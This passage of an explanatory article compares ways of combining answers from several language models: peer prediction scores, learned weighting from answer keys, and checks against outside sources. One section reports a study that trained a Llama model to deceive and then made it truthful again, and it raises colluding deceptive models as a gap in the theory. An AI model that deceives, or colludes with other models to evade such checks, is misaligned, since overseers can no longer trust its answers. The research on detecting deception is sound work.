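Here the source is the model being scored, and the target is the model whose answer the expert tries to predict. If reading the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.05 to 0.6, the source scores 2.48. If the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.96, the source scores 0.01. Simple agreement would count both cases as a match, but this score is low when the expert already expected the target's answer.

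Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, then used peer prediction scores to train it to be truthful again. Although the expert model had only 135 million parameters, this training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. In separate tests, model judges did worse than guessing at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times the size of the expert.

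In the training experiment, four copies of one model produced the scores, and only one had instructions to deceive, so the three honest copies could support one another. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover models that collude, and collusion could be a serious problem if most of a panel is deceptive.

Peer prediction also has a narrower aim than detecting errors. In the theory, an honest model reports what it believes. If four models all believe the same falsehood, they earn the highest expected reward by reporting it. The expert's estimate of how answers relate to one another helps expose a model that conceals what it believes, but it adds no evidence about whether the shared belief is true.

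### Learning from questions with known answers

A program can learn from questions with known answers which patterns of agreement tend to accompany right answers. Kallem's Multi-Model Consensus Reasoning Engine does this with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. For each answer, it records how similar the answer is to the others, how many answers are in the same group, how confident the model is, how well the model did on similar questions, and how a Mistral model rated the reasoning. Kallem trained several programs to predict the right answer from these features, using about 800 questions from each of four benchmarks and testing on 200 more.

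The best program was right 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. To test what agreement contributed, Kallem removed the features that measured it from a slightly simpler program. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 54.0%, below that of the best single model. Removing the confidence scores and the models' past records instead lowered accuracy to 55.3%. If the results are reliable, the program needs both the pattern of agreement and a record of when each model can be trusted. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, the best program's lead over the best single model was only about six questions out of 200, which could be due to chance.

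The answer key shows how agreement relates to truth, which the answers alone can't show. For example, it might show that when only Qwen gives a particular answer in arithmetic, that answer is usually right, or that agreement is weak evidence of truth on questions about popular myths. Kallem acknowledges that these patterns may not hold for other subjects or for new versions of the models.

Douven's study shows how an answer key can mislead when models may have already seen the answers. The study combined the models' forecasts using weights learned from 160 older questions, whose outcomes some of the models could have seen in training. A model that remembered the outcomes would look like a good forecaster. On the full set of older and newer questions, the large commercial models seemed 35.8% better than the small ones, but they were only 8.9% better on questions settled after every model's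 training. Douven considers the contaminated training questions a handicap for the learned weights. A simple weighted combination did about as well as a neural network, which suggests that most of the benefit came from giving models different weights.

Like the other voting rules, Kallem's program chooses among the answers the models have given, so it can't supply a right answer that none of them gave. It could learn to assign a low probability to a unanimous answer on a certain kind of question, which would be a useful warning.

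### Checking against outside sources

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that polling could become more truthful with access to something new, such as documents, tools, human feedback, a verifier trained on checked answers, or models trained on separate data. Each of these can bring in evidence that the original panel didn't have. If all four models misremember a date, a scan of the original document can correct them. Likewise, a program can fail its tests even if every model approved the code.

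An outside source, like an extra model in a panel, helps only if it doesn't contain the same mistake, so a website that repeats a popular myth is no use. Having a second model read the source is only a partial safeguard, because it may misread the source in the same way as the first.

Agreement can still help decide which answers to check first. Suppose a panel answers 1,000 queries and is unanimous on 600. If 5% of the unanimous answers and 40% of the rest are wrong, there are 30 errors in the first group and 160 in the second. Checking all 400 disputed answers would catch 160 of the 190 errors but miss the 30 in the unanimous answers, which nobody would have checked.

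Checking a random sample of unanimous answers would at least give an estimate of how often they are wrong, which more votes from the same panel couldn't provide. If 10 of 200 turned out to be wrong, the error rate among unanimous answers to similar queries would probably be between 3% and 9%.
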